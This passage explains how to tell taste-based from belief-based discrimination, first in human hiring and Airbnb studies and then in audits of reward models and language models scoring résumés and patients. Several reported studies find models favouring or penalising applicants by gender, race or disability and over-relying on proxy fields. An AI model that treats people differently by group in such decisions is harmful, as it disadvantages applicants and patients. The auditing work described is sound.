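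Researchers often try to find the cause by comparing decisions with outcomes. Suppose later stays show that white guests are better by 0.2 on average. A researcher who assumes that the host knew this will choose the second row and report a taste penalty of 0.10. But if the host believed the difference was 0.4, there is no taste penalty, and if the host believed the groups were equal, the penalty is 0.20. The outcomes do show that this host has a taste penalty, a mistaken belief, or both, because a host with accurate beliefs and no taste penalty would produce a gap of only 0.10.

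Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination, published in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018, to find out how often economists consider mistaken beliefs. All but three reported discrimination. Nearly half tested whether it came from taste or belief, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate. Bohren and colleagues think mistaken beliefs are a reasonable alternative explanation in almost all the papers. The papers' conclusions may still be right, but many findings of taste-based bias rest on the untested assumption that people's beliefs were accurate.

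### An experiment that measured beliefs

Bohren and colleagues then ran a hiring experiment in which they could measure decisions, beliefs and performance. They recruited 589 people in the United States and India to answer 50 math questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers, which gave age, gender, country and trivia such as a preference for tea or coffee, but nothing about math. The employers stated the most they would pay to hire each worker and received one cent for each question the hired worker had answered correctly. A random draw set the actual wage, so employers had no reason to misstate what they would pay.

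Because the profiles contained no signal of math ability, reliability was zero. In the formula, the gap in offers should then equal the full believed difference plus any taste penalty. After the first round of offers, the researchers asked the employers how many questions they thought each group had answered correctly on average:

| Comparison | Gap in offers (cents) | Gap in actual scores | Gap in believed scores |
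|---|---|---|---|
| Indian minus American workers | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Male minus female workers | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |

Employers offered American workers less than Indian workers, even though the Americans scored slightly higher. They expected the Indian workers to do much better, and this belief was more than enough to explain the gap. A researcher who had only the offers and actual scores would wrongly conclude that employers disliked Americans. The same researcher would infer a taste for hiring women worth 2.27 cents, because women's offers were below men's by much less than their scores were. Using the employers' actual beliefs reduces that figure to 0.84 cents.

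Even the smaller leftover amounts are weak evidence of taste. Employers who dislike risk may offer less than they expect to earn, which can make gaps in offers smaller than gaps in beliefs. Some may also have evened out pay because they thought it fair. The correlation between an employer's belief about a group and the wages offered to its members was only 0.10 to 0.15, so beliefs explained little of the variation in offers. The trivia served as a placebo, and tea drinkers were offered 0.52 cents more than coffee drinkers. Younger workers were offered 0.54 cents more than older ones, which is about the same difference, so the experiment provides little evidence of age discrimination.

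Finally, the researchers told the employers the true average for each group and showed them ten more profiles. Indian workers' advantage fell by half, to 1.07 cents. Men's advantage rose from 1.05 to 1.69 cents, because employers had underestimated the difference between men's and women's scores. The increase was only borderline significant in the simplest analysis, but it illustrates how correcting a mistaken belief can widen a gap. Bohren and colleagues conclude that mistaken beliefs caused most of the original discrimination, but half of the Indian workers' advantage remained after employers learned that the two nationalities had performed about equally. The researchers didn't ask about beliefs again, so they can't tell whether employers doubted the figures or had another reason for their offers.

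Math questions have right answers, which made it easy to check the employers' beliefs. Outside an experiment, the measure of performance may be biased too. Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that, when recording speeds, police officers are more likely to understate those of white drivers than those of minority drivers. Someone who used those records to test beliefs about who speeds could mistake an accurate belief for a false one, or the reverse.

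### When better information widens a gap

The formula describes a simple case in which quality and errors follow bell curves and the score rises linearly with expected quality. In this case, a gap due to belief always shrinks as reliability rises. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026) study a more general model of pay in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* and find that better information can also widen gaps.

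They divide the effect of better information on a group's average pay into two parts. The first comes from correcting misperceptions. As employers learn more about individuals, they rely less on their prior opinion of the group, which usually raises the pay of an underestimated group and lowers that of an overestimated one. The second comes from assigning workers to tasks that suit them better, and it never lowers a group's average pay.

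Better information is sure to narrow the gap between two equally skilled groups if five conditions hold:

- Employers overestimate the favored group.
- They underestimate the other group.
- More skilled workers do better at every task.
- Better signals always point to higher skill.
- The new information doesn't change who does which task.

Escudé and colleagues prove that if any one of these conditions fails, the gap may widen. Any gap also narrows when employers have nearly complete information, because they then pay people for what they can actually do.

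One of their examples breaks only the last condition. Half the workers in each group are skilled, but employers think the share is three quarters in group 1 and one quarter in group 2. On a routine task, a skilled worker produces 1 and an unskilled worker 0. On a demanding task, a skilled worker produces 4 and an unskilled worker loses 4. Employers see the result of a pass-or-fail test, give each worker the task with the higher expected output, and pay that amount. Average pay depends on how often the test is right:

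| Test accuracy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 1.78 | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 1.91 | 0.32 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The pay gap grows as the test's accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent. Group 1 workers who pass already do the demanding task, where it is worth a lot for employers to be surer of their skill. Employers still don't trust group 2 workers with that task even if they pass, so a better test adds little to their pay.

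This matters less for an evaluator who only gives a score, since no tasks are involved. But a test can still widen the gap in scores, depending on which files the researcher sends. Suppose an evaluator believes that half of group 1 and a tenth of group 2 are skilled, and scores each person by the probability of being skilled. Without a test, the scores are 0.50 and 0.10, a gap of 0.40. A pass on a test that is right 80 percent of the time raises them to 0.80 and 0.31, a gap of 0.49. A fail lowers them to 0.20 and 0.03, a gap of 0.17. If half the people in the researcher's files are skilled, half will pass, and the average gap falls to 0.33. If 95 percent are skilled, 77 percent will pass, and the average gap rises to 0.42.

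In the second case, a researcher who expected belief-based gaps to shrink might report a taste that doesn't exist. Escudé and colleagues make the same point about correspondence audits, in which the researcher chooses the applications. Researchers could detect the problem by using both weak and strong files and reporting how the gap changes for each.

### Reviews on Airbnb

The best-known field test of this kind used Airbnb, a website where hosts rent out rooms and homes. Cui, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy*, sent requests from fictitious guest accounts to 1,801 hosts in four experiments. Hosts were 19.2 percentage points less likely to accept guests with African American-sounding names than guests with white-sounding names. When the accounts had one positive review, the two acceptance rates were statistically indistinguishable. Marginal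 Revolution's *Reducing Discrimination with More Information* (2019), a blog post about the study, draws the usual conclusion that taste-based discrimination is weak and statistical discrimination is common.

The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The experiment may have been too small to detect a remaining gap. The gap also disappeared after a single review, whereas the formula would normally predict that it only shrinks. In the host example, one review halves the gap from 0.40 to 0.20.

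Another difficulty is that hosts either accept a guest or don't. Suppose the host with a taste penalty of 0.20 accepts anyone who scores above 0.4. With one review each, the host accepts the white guest, who scores 0.50, and rejects the Black guest, who scores 0.30. With four reviews each, they score 0.80 and 0.60, and the host accepts both. Good reviews can therefore eliminate the gap in acceptances without changing the taste penalty, because they raise nearly everyone's score above the threshold.

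A negative review provides a partial check because it should lower the scores. Washington University in St. Louis reported that acceptance rates also evened out when guests had a negative review, so positive reviews raising everyone above the acceptance threshold can't be the whole explanation. But a negative review might put most guests of both races below the threshold, which would also hide a taste. Asking hosts to rate guests on a scale would avoid both problems, though a researcher can't easily do that without revealing the study.

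Information has to be credible to affect a decision. A Cato Institute research brief based on the same study stresses that hosts must be able to trust and verify a review. In the formula, a claim that nobody can check has a reliability near zero, so it barely changes the gap. A gap that persists after a researcher adds weak information is therefore not evidence of taste.

### Signals that count for less in one group

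The test assumes that extra information is equally convincing for both groups. Suppose the host with no taste penalty trusts white guests' reviews more. Four reviews raise reliability to 0.8 for the white guest but only to 0.6 for the Black guest, perhaps because the host suspects that Black guests' reviewers were being polite. The scores become

white guest: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84,

Black guest: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.52.

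The gap grows from 0.20 to 0.32, and a researcher who looked only at this change would wrongly attribute it to taste. Varying the reviews shows the mistake, because a fixed taste penalty would be the same for good and bad reviews. If the four reviews average −1 instead of 1, the white guest scores −0.76 and the Black guest −0.68, so the gap reverses.

In the 2004 résumé experiment, better résumés helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names. Lower trust in Black applicants' credentials might also explain this difference, though the threshold for a callback could produce the same pattern.

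Bohren and colleagues add that the extra signals must be of the same kind as the original one. If a researcher adds a test score to a file that already lists education, evaluators may think education is more informative for men and test scores are more informative for women. The change in the gap then reflects both the additional information and these beliefs about how informative each signal is. Increasing the number of reviews from one to five is safer than adding a new type of evidence.

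People may also see the same evidence differently depending on whom it concerns. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023) found that people tend to see signals about a person as more typical of that person's group, compared with another group, than they are. If hosts read a Black guest's reviews as 0.25 points worse than identical reviews of a white guest, this misreading adds 0.125 points to the gap when reliability is 0.5 and 0.20 points when it is 0.8. More information widens a gap caused by misreading, even though the hosts neither dislike the group nor mean to treat it differently.

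### Information that evaluators don't use

Adding information to a file has no effect if nobody reads it. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, asked people to judge whether candidates had scored above a certain level on a math and science test. The evaluators knew each candidate's gender, and what share of the men and what share of the women in the pool had done so. They could also buy up to five imperfect clues about each candidate for five cents each.

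The evaluators bought no clues in nearly a quarter of cases, and the median was two. Someone who weighed the costs and benefits correctly would always have bought at least three. Evaluators whose first impressions were more distorted by the comparison between men and women were less likely to buy clues that could have corrected those impressions. The evaluators misjudged 25 percent of candidates, compared with 16 percent in a version of the experiment where they had to look at all five clues.

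If attention also depends on the group, the test can fail in either direction. For *Attention Discrimination* (2016), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues sent job and apartment applications and monitored how much information the recipients looked up. Employers put less effort into inspecting résumés with negatively stereotyped minority names, while landlords looked up more information about minority applicants.

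Bartoš and colleagues explain the difference by how selective each market is. An employer who accepts few applicants saves time by skipping those who seem unlikely to succeed. A landlord who would accept most applicants has more reason to check the doubtful ones. A researcher who adds good evidence to every file may therefore find that it barely helps minority job applicants, because many employers never read it. The result could look like taste even though employers' beliefs about the applicants determined what they read. Recording who opened the information, or putting it where nobody can miss it, reduces this problem.

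### Tastes presented as beliefs

Asking people for their beliefs works only if they answer honestly. An employer who dislikes a group may say that its members do worse work, because that sounds more respectable. Bohren and colleagues tested for this by offering half of the employers in their study large rewards for accurate predictions. The answers were nearly the same with and without the rewards, which is good evidence against deliberate misreporting. But rewards can't correct a person who has come to believe a convenient excuse. Coffman and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyting in which people tended to seek out information that suited their motives and used it to justify discrimination.

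Bohren and colleagues suggest telling people the facts about the groups, which should correct an honest mistake but not a belief that hides dislike. This works in the simple model, but Coffman and colleagues found that people can misuse correct figures without any sign of dislike. Their evaluators could see each gender's true success rate throughout. Candidates from a gender with a 60 percent success rate were still 6 percentage points more likely to receive a favorable judgment when the other gender's rate was 40 percent than when it was also 60 percent. The other gender's rate should not have mattered, since the candidate's own chance of success was the same. Dislike is an unlikely explanation, because the effect helped both women and men when their group had the higher rate, and the evaluators showed no overall bias against either gender.

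Telling people about a group difference can also make them pay more attention to it. Bohren and colleagues warn that an employer who learns that a performance difference is smaller than expected might still discriminate more, because the employer now gives it more weight. Conversely, someone who invented a belief to justify a dislike may drop the belief when the evidence makes it embarrassing, and the researcher will wrongly record an honest mistake. Repeating the test later, when nobody has just mentioned the facts, would help to show whether the person's decisions had really changed.

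## Finding out why a learned model treats groups differently

Researchers separate taste from belief in people by changing what the decision maker knows. The same method works on a learned model, but the results are harder to interpret because the model may treat groups differently for a different reason than the people whose judgments it learned from.

### How the cause can change in training

Because a reward model has no likes or beliefs in the ordinary sense, "taste-based" and "statistical" can only describe how a gap between groups behaves when the text contains more relevant information. A taste-based gap stays the same, and a statistical one normally shrinks.

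Suppose hosts like the one in the earlier example hold a belief about the groups that lowers Black guests' scores by 0.20 when each guest has one review and by 0.08 when each has four. If a developer trains a reward model only on their ratings of guests with one review, a fixed deduction of 0.20 will fit those ratings perfectly. The model may then deduct 0.20 from Black guests with four reviews too, as it would if the hosts' bias came from taste instead of belief.

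Conversely, a model can show a gap between groups even though its raters had none. If the model lacks information the raters had, it may use group membership to guess that information, as in the earlier example of public service. The gap will then shrink as the files become more detailed.

Some gaps may not come from human judgments. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), language models assigned tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ. The models developed biases about the groups anyway, and their assignments were less fair than those of human participants.

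### Five steps

An auditor can narrow down the causes of a gap in five steps:

1. Score each matched pair in a short version and a detailed one, and compare the gaps. The added details should be relevant to the task and identical for both members of the pair.
2. Check that the model uses the added details by replacing a strong one with a weak one. If the score barely moves, a constant gap is not evidence of taste.
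3. Where outcomes are known, calculate how much they differ between groups among people with otherwise similar files, and compare this difference with the gap.
4. Test the base model on the same pairs, before any training on human judgments.
5. Ask the original raters, or people like them, to judge the same pairs.

The third step requires score gaps and performance differences to be in the same unit. If a year of experience adds 0.1 to the reward model's score and 2 points to later performance ratings, a score gap of 0.20 corresponds to 4 points of performance. For the fourth step, the auditor can prompt the base model to choose between the two versions and record the log-odds of its choice. These can be compared with the reward model's score gap because a difference between two Bradley–Terry scores is also a log-odds. The application files should be in the responses rather than the prompts,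 because scores under different prompts have no common scale.

The table shows invented results for five reward models. Each cell lists the gap for short files, then the gap for detailed ones.

| Model | Model's gap | Gap that outcomes support | Raters' gap | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.20 | 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.20 | The model copied the raters' taste |
| B | 0.20, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.08 | It copied an accurate belief |
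| C | 0.20, 0.08 | 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.08 | It copied a mistaken belief |
| D | 0.20, 0.20 | 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.08 | It turned the raters' belief into a fixed deduction |
| E | 0.20, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.08 | 0, 0 | It uses the group to replace information that the raters had |

An ordinary paired test on short files would show a gap of 0.20 for all five models. Testing the base model helps answer a different question, whether the gap came from the raters. If model A's base model already had a gap of 0.20, the match with the raters could be a coincidence, and the auditor would need to retrain the model on other raters' judgments to find out.

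Most reward-model gaps found so far lack this kind of diagnosis. Demir and colleagues showed that a reward model scores identical answers higher under white and male prompts, but they did not show whether more information about the user would change that. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared image scores with the shares of men and women in each job, but those shares could explain only part of the gap. The most detailed diagnoses concern language models that make decisions directly.

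### Varying the information

*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the first step to ten language models. The researchers took 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, and made three versions of each, one labeled male, one labeled female and one with no gender given. The models scored every version from 0 to 10. They then repeated the test with random selections of about 10, 40 and 60 percent of each résumé. All ten models ranked the women's versions higher on average. For eight of them, the gap did not change significantly with the length of the résumé, so the researchers classified any bias in those models as taste-based.

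The test could easily have missed a shrinking gap. It converted the scores of the three versions into ranks, so a woman's version that leads by 3 points gets the same rank as one that leads by 1. The researchers also counted a change as real only if its p-value was below 0.0005, to allow for about 100 tests. The models may also have ignored the extra information, which only a check like the second step can rule out.

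Other researchers infer the cause without varying the information. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, had GPT-4o score invented Mexican CVs for six occupations, then switched the first name and stated gender and had it score them again. The model scored nurses' CVs higher when the candidate was a woman and truck drivers' CVs higher when the candidate was a man. The researchers had predicted this pattern from statistical discrimination based on stereotypes. But tastes can also depend on the job, since a person may dislike male nurses without doubting their skill. The model also favored women as chief financial officers, which a simple stereotype would not predict.

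### How much the evidence supports

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, carried out the third step in a simulation where they knew each patient's true risk. Each prompt described two invented patients with a list of numbers, and a language model chose which patient should get priority. The main version used 12 numbers. Eight always helped determine the patient's true risk. The other four were proxies, meaning their values tended to differ between two groups, although the prompt never mentioned the groups.

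To measure how much the language model relied on the proxies, the researchers took one patient in each of 99 pairs and replaced the four proxy values with those the same patient would have had in the other group. Reliance is the resulting percentage-point change in how often the model chose that patient. They compared the model's reliance with that of the rule that generated the true risks and that of a statistical regression fitted to the same 80 example patients in the model's prompt.

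When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance on them was zero, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved by 24 points. When the researchers made the proxies predictive enough to move the regression by 23 points, DeepSeek moved by 21. An ordinary audit would report almost the same bias in both cases, even though the first result is nearly all over-reliance and the second is about what the evidence supports. If the regression had moved by 40 points, DeepSeek's 21 would have been under-reliance.

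Even the second result was right only by coincidence, because the model hardly responded to the evidence. Across three of the four models, reliance rose by an average of only 0.5 points for every 10-point rise in the regression's reliance. A repeated measurement of the fourth, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave 2.8 points. An auditor who compares a gap with the truth in a single setting could therefore mistake a coincidental match for an accurate belief. The auditor would catch this mistake by varying how predictive the cue is, as Wu and Xiao did.

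Under-reliance also occurred in a version without example patients. With 6 and 18 fields, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the true rule when the proxies had neutral medical names, but its reliance was about 10 to 12 points too low when the same numbers had names such as "community health index." The model may have learned to be careful with information about neighborhoods. It may also have read a high health index as a sign of lower need, despite the prompt's statement that higher numbers were worse.

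Part of the over-reliance had nothing to do with groups. Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four ranges and displayed them either as levels 1 to 4 or as arbitrary two-letter codes. The proxies still predicted nothing:

| Model | Original numbers | Levels 1 to 4 | Letter codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
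| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Regression on the same examples | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Ordered levels produced more reliance than unordered codes in all four models, though the difference for DeepSeek was not statistically significant. The models seem to have treated a higher level as a sign of greater need. If one group tends to have higher levels, this tendency produces a gap between groups without any taste or belief about them. Real files contain many ordered fields, including income bands and credit tiers, so replacing their values with unordered codes is an easy additional check.

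In a test with real hospital records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose which of two discharged patients to call first. When the researchers replaced one patient's insurer and source of admission with values typical of patients of the other race, the model's choices changed by only 0.2 points on average. But when they changed the insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid and made Medicaid predictive of risk, the choices moved by 40 points, although the true rule justified a change of only 10. An auditor who saw only the first result might have wrongly concluded that the model ignored insurers.

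Accuracy did not reveal this. In one setting, the four models' reliance differed by 17 points while their accuracy differed by about 2. Wu and Xiao did not test people, so human raters may read a scale the same way. They also do not address whether a decision maker should use a predictive proxy at all, which matters because a gap can match the evidence and still be illegal or unfair.

### Before and after training on preferences

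*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the largest comparison of models before and after training on human judgments. It covers 29 models and 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment. Nine were base models, and the other 20 had gone through post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Ten of the 20 could be paired with their own base versions.

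For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates with realistic education, grades, skills and work experience. They made eight versions of each résumé by stating the candidate's gender, race (Black or white) and disability status. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates. The two differed in qualifications as well as group, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects.

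These are the results for the ten matched pairs. The first two columns show how much each characteristic changed the odds that a model would choose a candidate. The last two, calculated from the study's regression, express the same effects in months of work experience.

| Characteristic | Odds, base | Odds, post-trained | Growth of effect | Months, base | Months, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
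| Female | +2.6% | +13.5% | 396% | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Black | +1.9% | +10.1% | 413% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Disabled | −3.4% | −8.3% | 152% | −4.4 | −2.6 |

The growth figures are large partly because the starting effects were close to zero, which also makes the figures unstable. In an earlier version of the study, with 27 models, they were 325, 330 and 171 percent.

The last two columns suggest that most of the increase in the effect of group membership may come from less random choices rather than a new preference for some groups. The base models chose almost at random, and post-training made them respond more strongly to everything in the résumé. The effect of a year of work experience grew by 326 percent, nearly as much as the effects of gender and race. Relative to the effect of work experience, the advantages of women and Black candidates grew by only about a fifth. Relative to the effect of grades,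 they grew by between 40 and 50 percent. The disability penalty shrank on both measures. Post-training still made group membership matter more for who gets chosen, which is what concerns an applicant.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, similarly compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models, each from a different developer. Qualifications explained 9 percent of the variation in the base models' choices and 17 percent after post-training. The share that demographics explained barely changed, from 1.5 to 1.6 percent.

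Post-training produced small average shifts toward Black and female candidates, of 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, but these came largely from a few unusual models. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 penalized Black candidates by about 7 points before post-training and hardly at all afterward. Without these two models, the average shift for race was close to zero. The shift for age was more consistent. Post-training lowered the callback rate of older candidates by 3.6 points on average, with decreases in eight of the ten models.

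Neither study isolates the effect of a reward model, because post-training has several stages. Bone and colleagues also tested intermediate versions of Olmo 3, which its developer publishes. The age penalty appeared mainly during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and uses no reward model. The model's ability to choose qualified candidates also improved most during that stage. A developer who suspects a reward model should therefore compare the language model just before and just after the stage that uses it.

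### Candidates without work experience

Wang, Shen and Thaler also looked for signs of statistical bias. Some of their candidates had no work experience, and the résumés of these candidates omitted their skills too, because skills appeared only in the descriptions of past jobs. For the 20 post-trained models, the effects of group membership on the odds were:

| Characteristic | Candidate has work experience | Candidate has none |
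|---|---|---|
| Female | +14.6% | +10.1% |
| Black | +9.9% | +7.8% |
| Disabled | −6.9% | −11.4% |

All three groups did worse when the résumé contained less information, though the difference for Black candidates could be due to chance. In the ten matched pairs, post-training significantly increased this extra loss for all three groups. Wang, Shen and Thaler compare the pattern to statistical discrimination by employers, but do not settle whether the models' implied beliefs are accurate.

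The disability result fits this account well, because the penalty shrinks with more information. The result for women needs an additional explanation, because their advantage grows with more information. In the formula for an evaluator's score, the believed average for women would have to be low, and a fixed bonus would have to more than make up for it. Neither taste nor belief alone would describe these models well.

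However, having no work experience lowered a candidate's odds by 97 percent, so the models treated it as a serious flaw and not just as missing information. The group effects may differ because the models scored weak candidates differently, not because the résumés contained less information. An auditor could avoid this problem by giving every candidate five years of experience and varying only how much detail the résumé provides about it.

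The researchers also investigated why only disability, of the three characteristics, carried a penalty. They found that disability was underrepresented in Olmo 3's post-training data compared with gender and race. Inside the models, post-training shifted the effect of a disability label in a more negative direction than the effects of gender and race labels. Both findings are consistent with a shortage of training examples about disability, but a direct test would require adding such examples and retraining the model.

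### Testing the raters

The fifth step is the hardest, because developers rarely publish who their raters were. Wang, Shen and Thaler instead compared their models with employers, using a review of 169 correspondence experiments from 2005 to 2020:

| Comparison | Employers' callback ratio | Post-trained models' odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Black to white candidates | 0.68 | 1.08 |
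| Disabled to nondisabled candidates | 0.59 | 0.94 |

The models don't reproduce the average employer's behavior. But they learned from the judgments of raters, not employers, and the experiments on employers used different résumés, jobs and countries. The raters may have favored Black candidates, or training may have produced a preference that the raters didn't have.

Asking raters to judge the same short and detailed files as the model would help distinguish these possibilities. If the raters' gap shrinks with more detail and the model's doesn't, the model has probably learned a fixed deduction from a belief, as in row D of the invented results. The raters should see exactly what the model receives, because otherwise a difference between them could come from extra information rather than the training.

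### What a model's stated beliefs can reveal

Researchers can ask people what they believe about a group, and they can try the same with a language model. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) had models invent workers in 41 occupations and compared the results with US labor statistics. The models generated too few women in jobs held mostly by men and too many in jobs held mostly by women. In an occupation where 36 percent of workers were women, the share of women among the models' invented workers was about 6 percentage points too low.

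Such errors may come from human stereotypes. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) found that earlier models' choices matched people's beliefs about who does each job more closely than they matched the actual shares of men and women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), newer models wrote about more women overall, but they still ranked jobs from most male to most female in an order that resembled human judgments.

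A mistaken belief about who holds a job may not be the cause of a hiring gap, because the share of nurses who are men is weak evidence of how good a particular male nurse is. A model's answers about groups may also be a poor guide to its other behavior. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that models can pass direct tests of social bias and still associate groups with stereotypes in indirect ones. Many reward models produce only a score, so an auditor can't ask them about groups at all.

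An auditor can test a suspected assumption more directly by supplying the fact that the model would otherwise have to infer. For example, if the auditor thinks that a reward model scores women lower because it associates them with leaving a job sooner, the auditor can add to both files a statement that the candidate has signed a five-year contract. If the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.05 with this statement but stays at 0.20 with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, the expected length of stay probably explains most of the gap. If the gap stays at 0.20 with both, the auditor should check whether the contract statement raises the score of a candidate with a history of short jobs. If it does, the explanation is probably wrong. If it doesn't, the model may simply not use the statement, and the cause remains unknown.

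## Choosing a correction and testing it

A developer can almost always make a gap disappear from an audit, but whether that makes the scores fairer depends on what caused the gap. Suppose a reward model scores Black guests 0.20 below white guests with identical files. If the gap comes from raters' dislike of Black guests, removing it loses no useful information. If the gap makes up for information missing from the files, the model will misjudge people in both groups when the gap is removed without adding that information.

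### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of the gap | Remedy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Stop the cue from affecting the score | Other details may still reveal the group |
| Mistaken belief | Correct the raters' belief, or train on measured outcomes | The outcomes may be biased too |
| Accurate belief | Collect better information about individuals, then decide whether to allow the remaining gap | The remaining gap may be illegal |
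| Missing information | Add it to the files | It may be hard to collect |

A taste penalty contains no information about quality, so the developer can train the model to give both versions of a text the same score.

Hosts who want considerate guests but wrongly expect Black guests to be less considerate have a sound goal, so only their belief needs correcting. The developer can tell raters the true group averages and collect new ratings, or train on a measured outcome such as the condition of the room after a stay. Either way, the developer has to retrain the model, because correcting the raters doesn't change what it has already learned. Telling raters the true averages may also only partly remove the bias. In the hiring experiment by Bohren and colleagues, half of the Indian workers' advantage remained after employers learned the true averages.

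Measured outcomes can also be biased. Isley and colleagues cite a healthcare algorithm that predicted medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. White patients spend more than equally sick Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Arrests pose a similar problem, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel, because police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offense. Developers of crime prediction tools therefore often use arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less biased.

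If the belief is accurate, better information about individuals will usually shrink the gap. In the earlier example, going from one review to four reduced it from 0.20 to 0.08. More reviews would reduce it further, but at some point the developer has to decide whether the model may use group membership to guess what the reviews don't show.

Missing information can do harm even when a model's predictions are right on average. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighborhood and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighborhood default at similar rates, the estimates are correct on average for both groups. But the bank will still reject creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk neighborhoods. Adding income and credit history would correct this.

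When a gap has several causes, it makes sense to add the missing information first. The developer can then run the audit again and see how much of the gap remains.

### When an accurate guess is illegal

US law often forbids treating people differently because of a prediction about their group, even if the prediction is accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that the ban on disparate treatment (treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex) covers both taste-based and statistical discrimination. An employer may not refuse to hire women because he or his customers prefer working with men. He also may not penalize women based on convincing statistics that they leave the workforce more often.

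The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle to pensions in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978). Because women live longer than men on average, the department required its 2,000 female employees to make larger pension contributions than its 10,000 male employees. The Court accepted that the generalization was true but ruled the practice illegal because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which governs employment, protects each worker as an individual. Many women die younger than the average man, and those women had paid more without living to collect the extra benefits.

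Employers may hire by sex if a job requires it, but this exception is narrow. The federal rule, eCFR's *Sex as a bona fide occupational qualification*, does not let an employer use the exception to refuse to hire a woman because of assumptions about women in general, such as that they have a higher turnover rate.

A rule that never mentions a group can also be illegal. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer whose test or requirement disproportionately excludes a protected group must show that it is necessary for the job. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a power company's rule that employees needed a high school diploma to be promoted. The rule had excluded most Black employees and had little to do with job performance.

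These rules limit the remedies as well as the original model. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college whose applicants need letters from teachers, some of whom write weaker letters for Black students. Only an algorithm that knows each applicant's race can learn that Black students earn better college grades than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. But this correction uses race to score applicants, and Kleinberg and colleagues say its legal status is not entirely clear.

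Ignoring the group can also be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that women are less likely to commit violent crimes than men with similar criminal records. A risk score that ignores gender therefore overstates the danger women pose, so some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate scores for men and women. Government bodies may use protected characteristics in limited ways if they have a strong enough justification.

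Whether any of this applies to a reward model depends on how people use it. These issues clearly arise if it ranks job applicants. If it helps train a general chatbot, it may be further from any decision the law covers, but its developer still has to decide whether users should get different answers because of an accurate generalization about their group.

### Four corrections to one admissions model

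Isley and colleagues compared several remedies on their data set of applications to a master's program. They again trained models on scores biased in favor of men and checked which applicants each model would put in the top fifth. They also measured how well a model could predict gender from each set of features, using AUC, the chance that the model, given one man and one woman, correctly picks the man. Guessing gives 50 percent, and the original embeddings gave 99.6 percent.

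| Remedy | How it works | Gap in the paired test |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalization | Adjust every feature so that it no longer correlates with gender | Moderate |
| Redaction | Replace names, pronouns and other cues with neutral ones before computing the features | None, by design |
| Averaging | Score the male and female versions of each application and average the two | None, by design |
| Rubric | Use only criteria that admissions officers consider relevant | Almost none |

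Complete orthogonalization would force the share of women among those admitted to equal their share of applicants. That is fair if male and female applicants are equally qualified, but otherwise it penalizes the stronger group. Here it led to a weaker class than the rubric did. Isley and colleagues warn that it might also count as illegal gender balancing. The paired test still found a gap, perhaps because editing the name and pronouns can change features that don't correlate with gender across real applicants.

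Redaction always passes a paired test that changes only the redacted cues, because removing them makes both versions of an application identical. But a model could still identify gender from subtler patterns in the redacted applications, with an AUC of 81.3 percent. A model trained on biased scores can use those patterns to favor men, and the test would miss this because it doesn't change them.

### Why averaging passed the test and penalized women

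Averaging did better than orthogonalization and redaction in general. But it admitted substantially fewer women than the rubric, and a less academically prepared class.

The earlier example of public service, for which a fair judge adds 2 points, shows how this can happen. A model with no record of it adds the correct average for each group, 1.2 points for a woman and 0.6 for a man. Averaging over the male and female versions of each application adds 0.9 points for everyone:

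| | Correct average | Before averaging | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Men | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gap in the paired test | – | 0.6 | 0 |

The gap disappears, but women now score 0.3 points too low on average and men 0.3 too high. Recording who had done public service would also remove the gap, without causing these errors.

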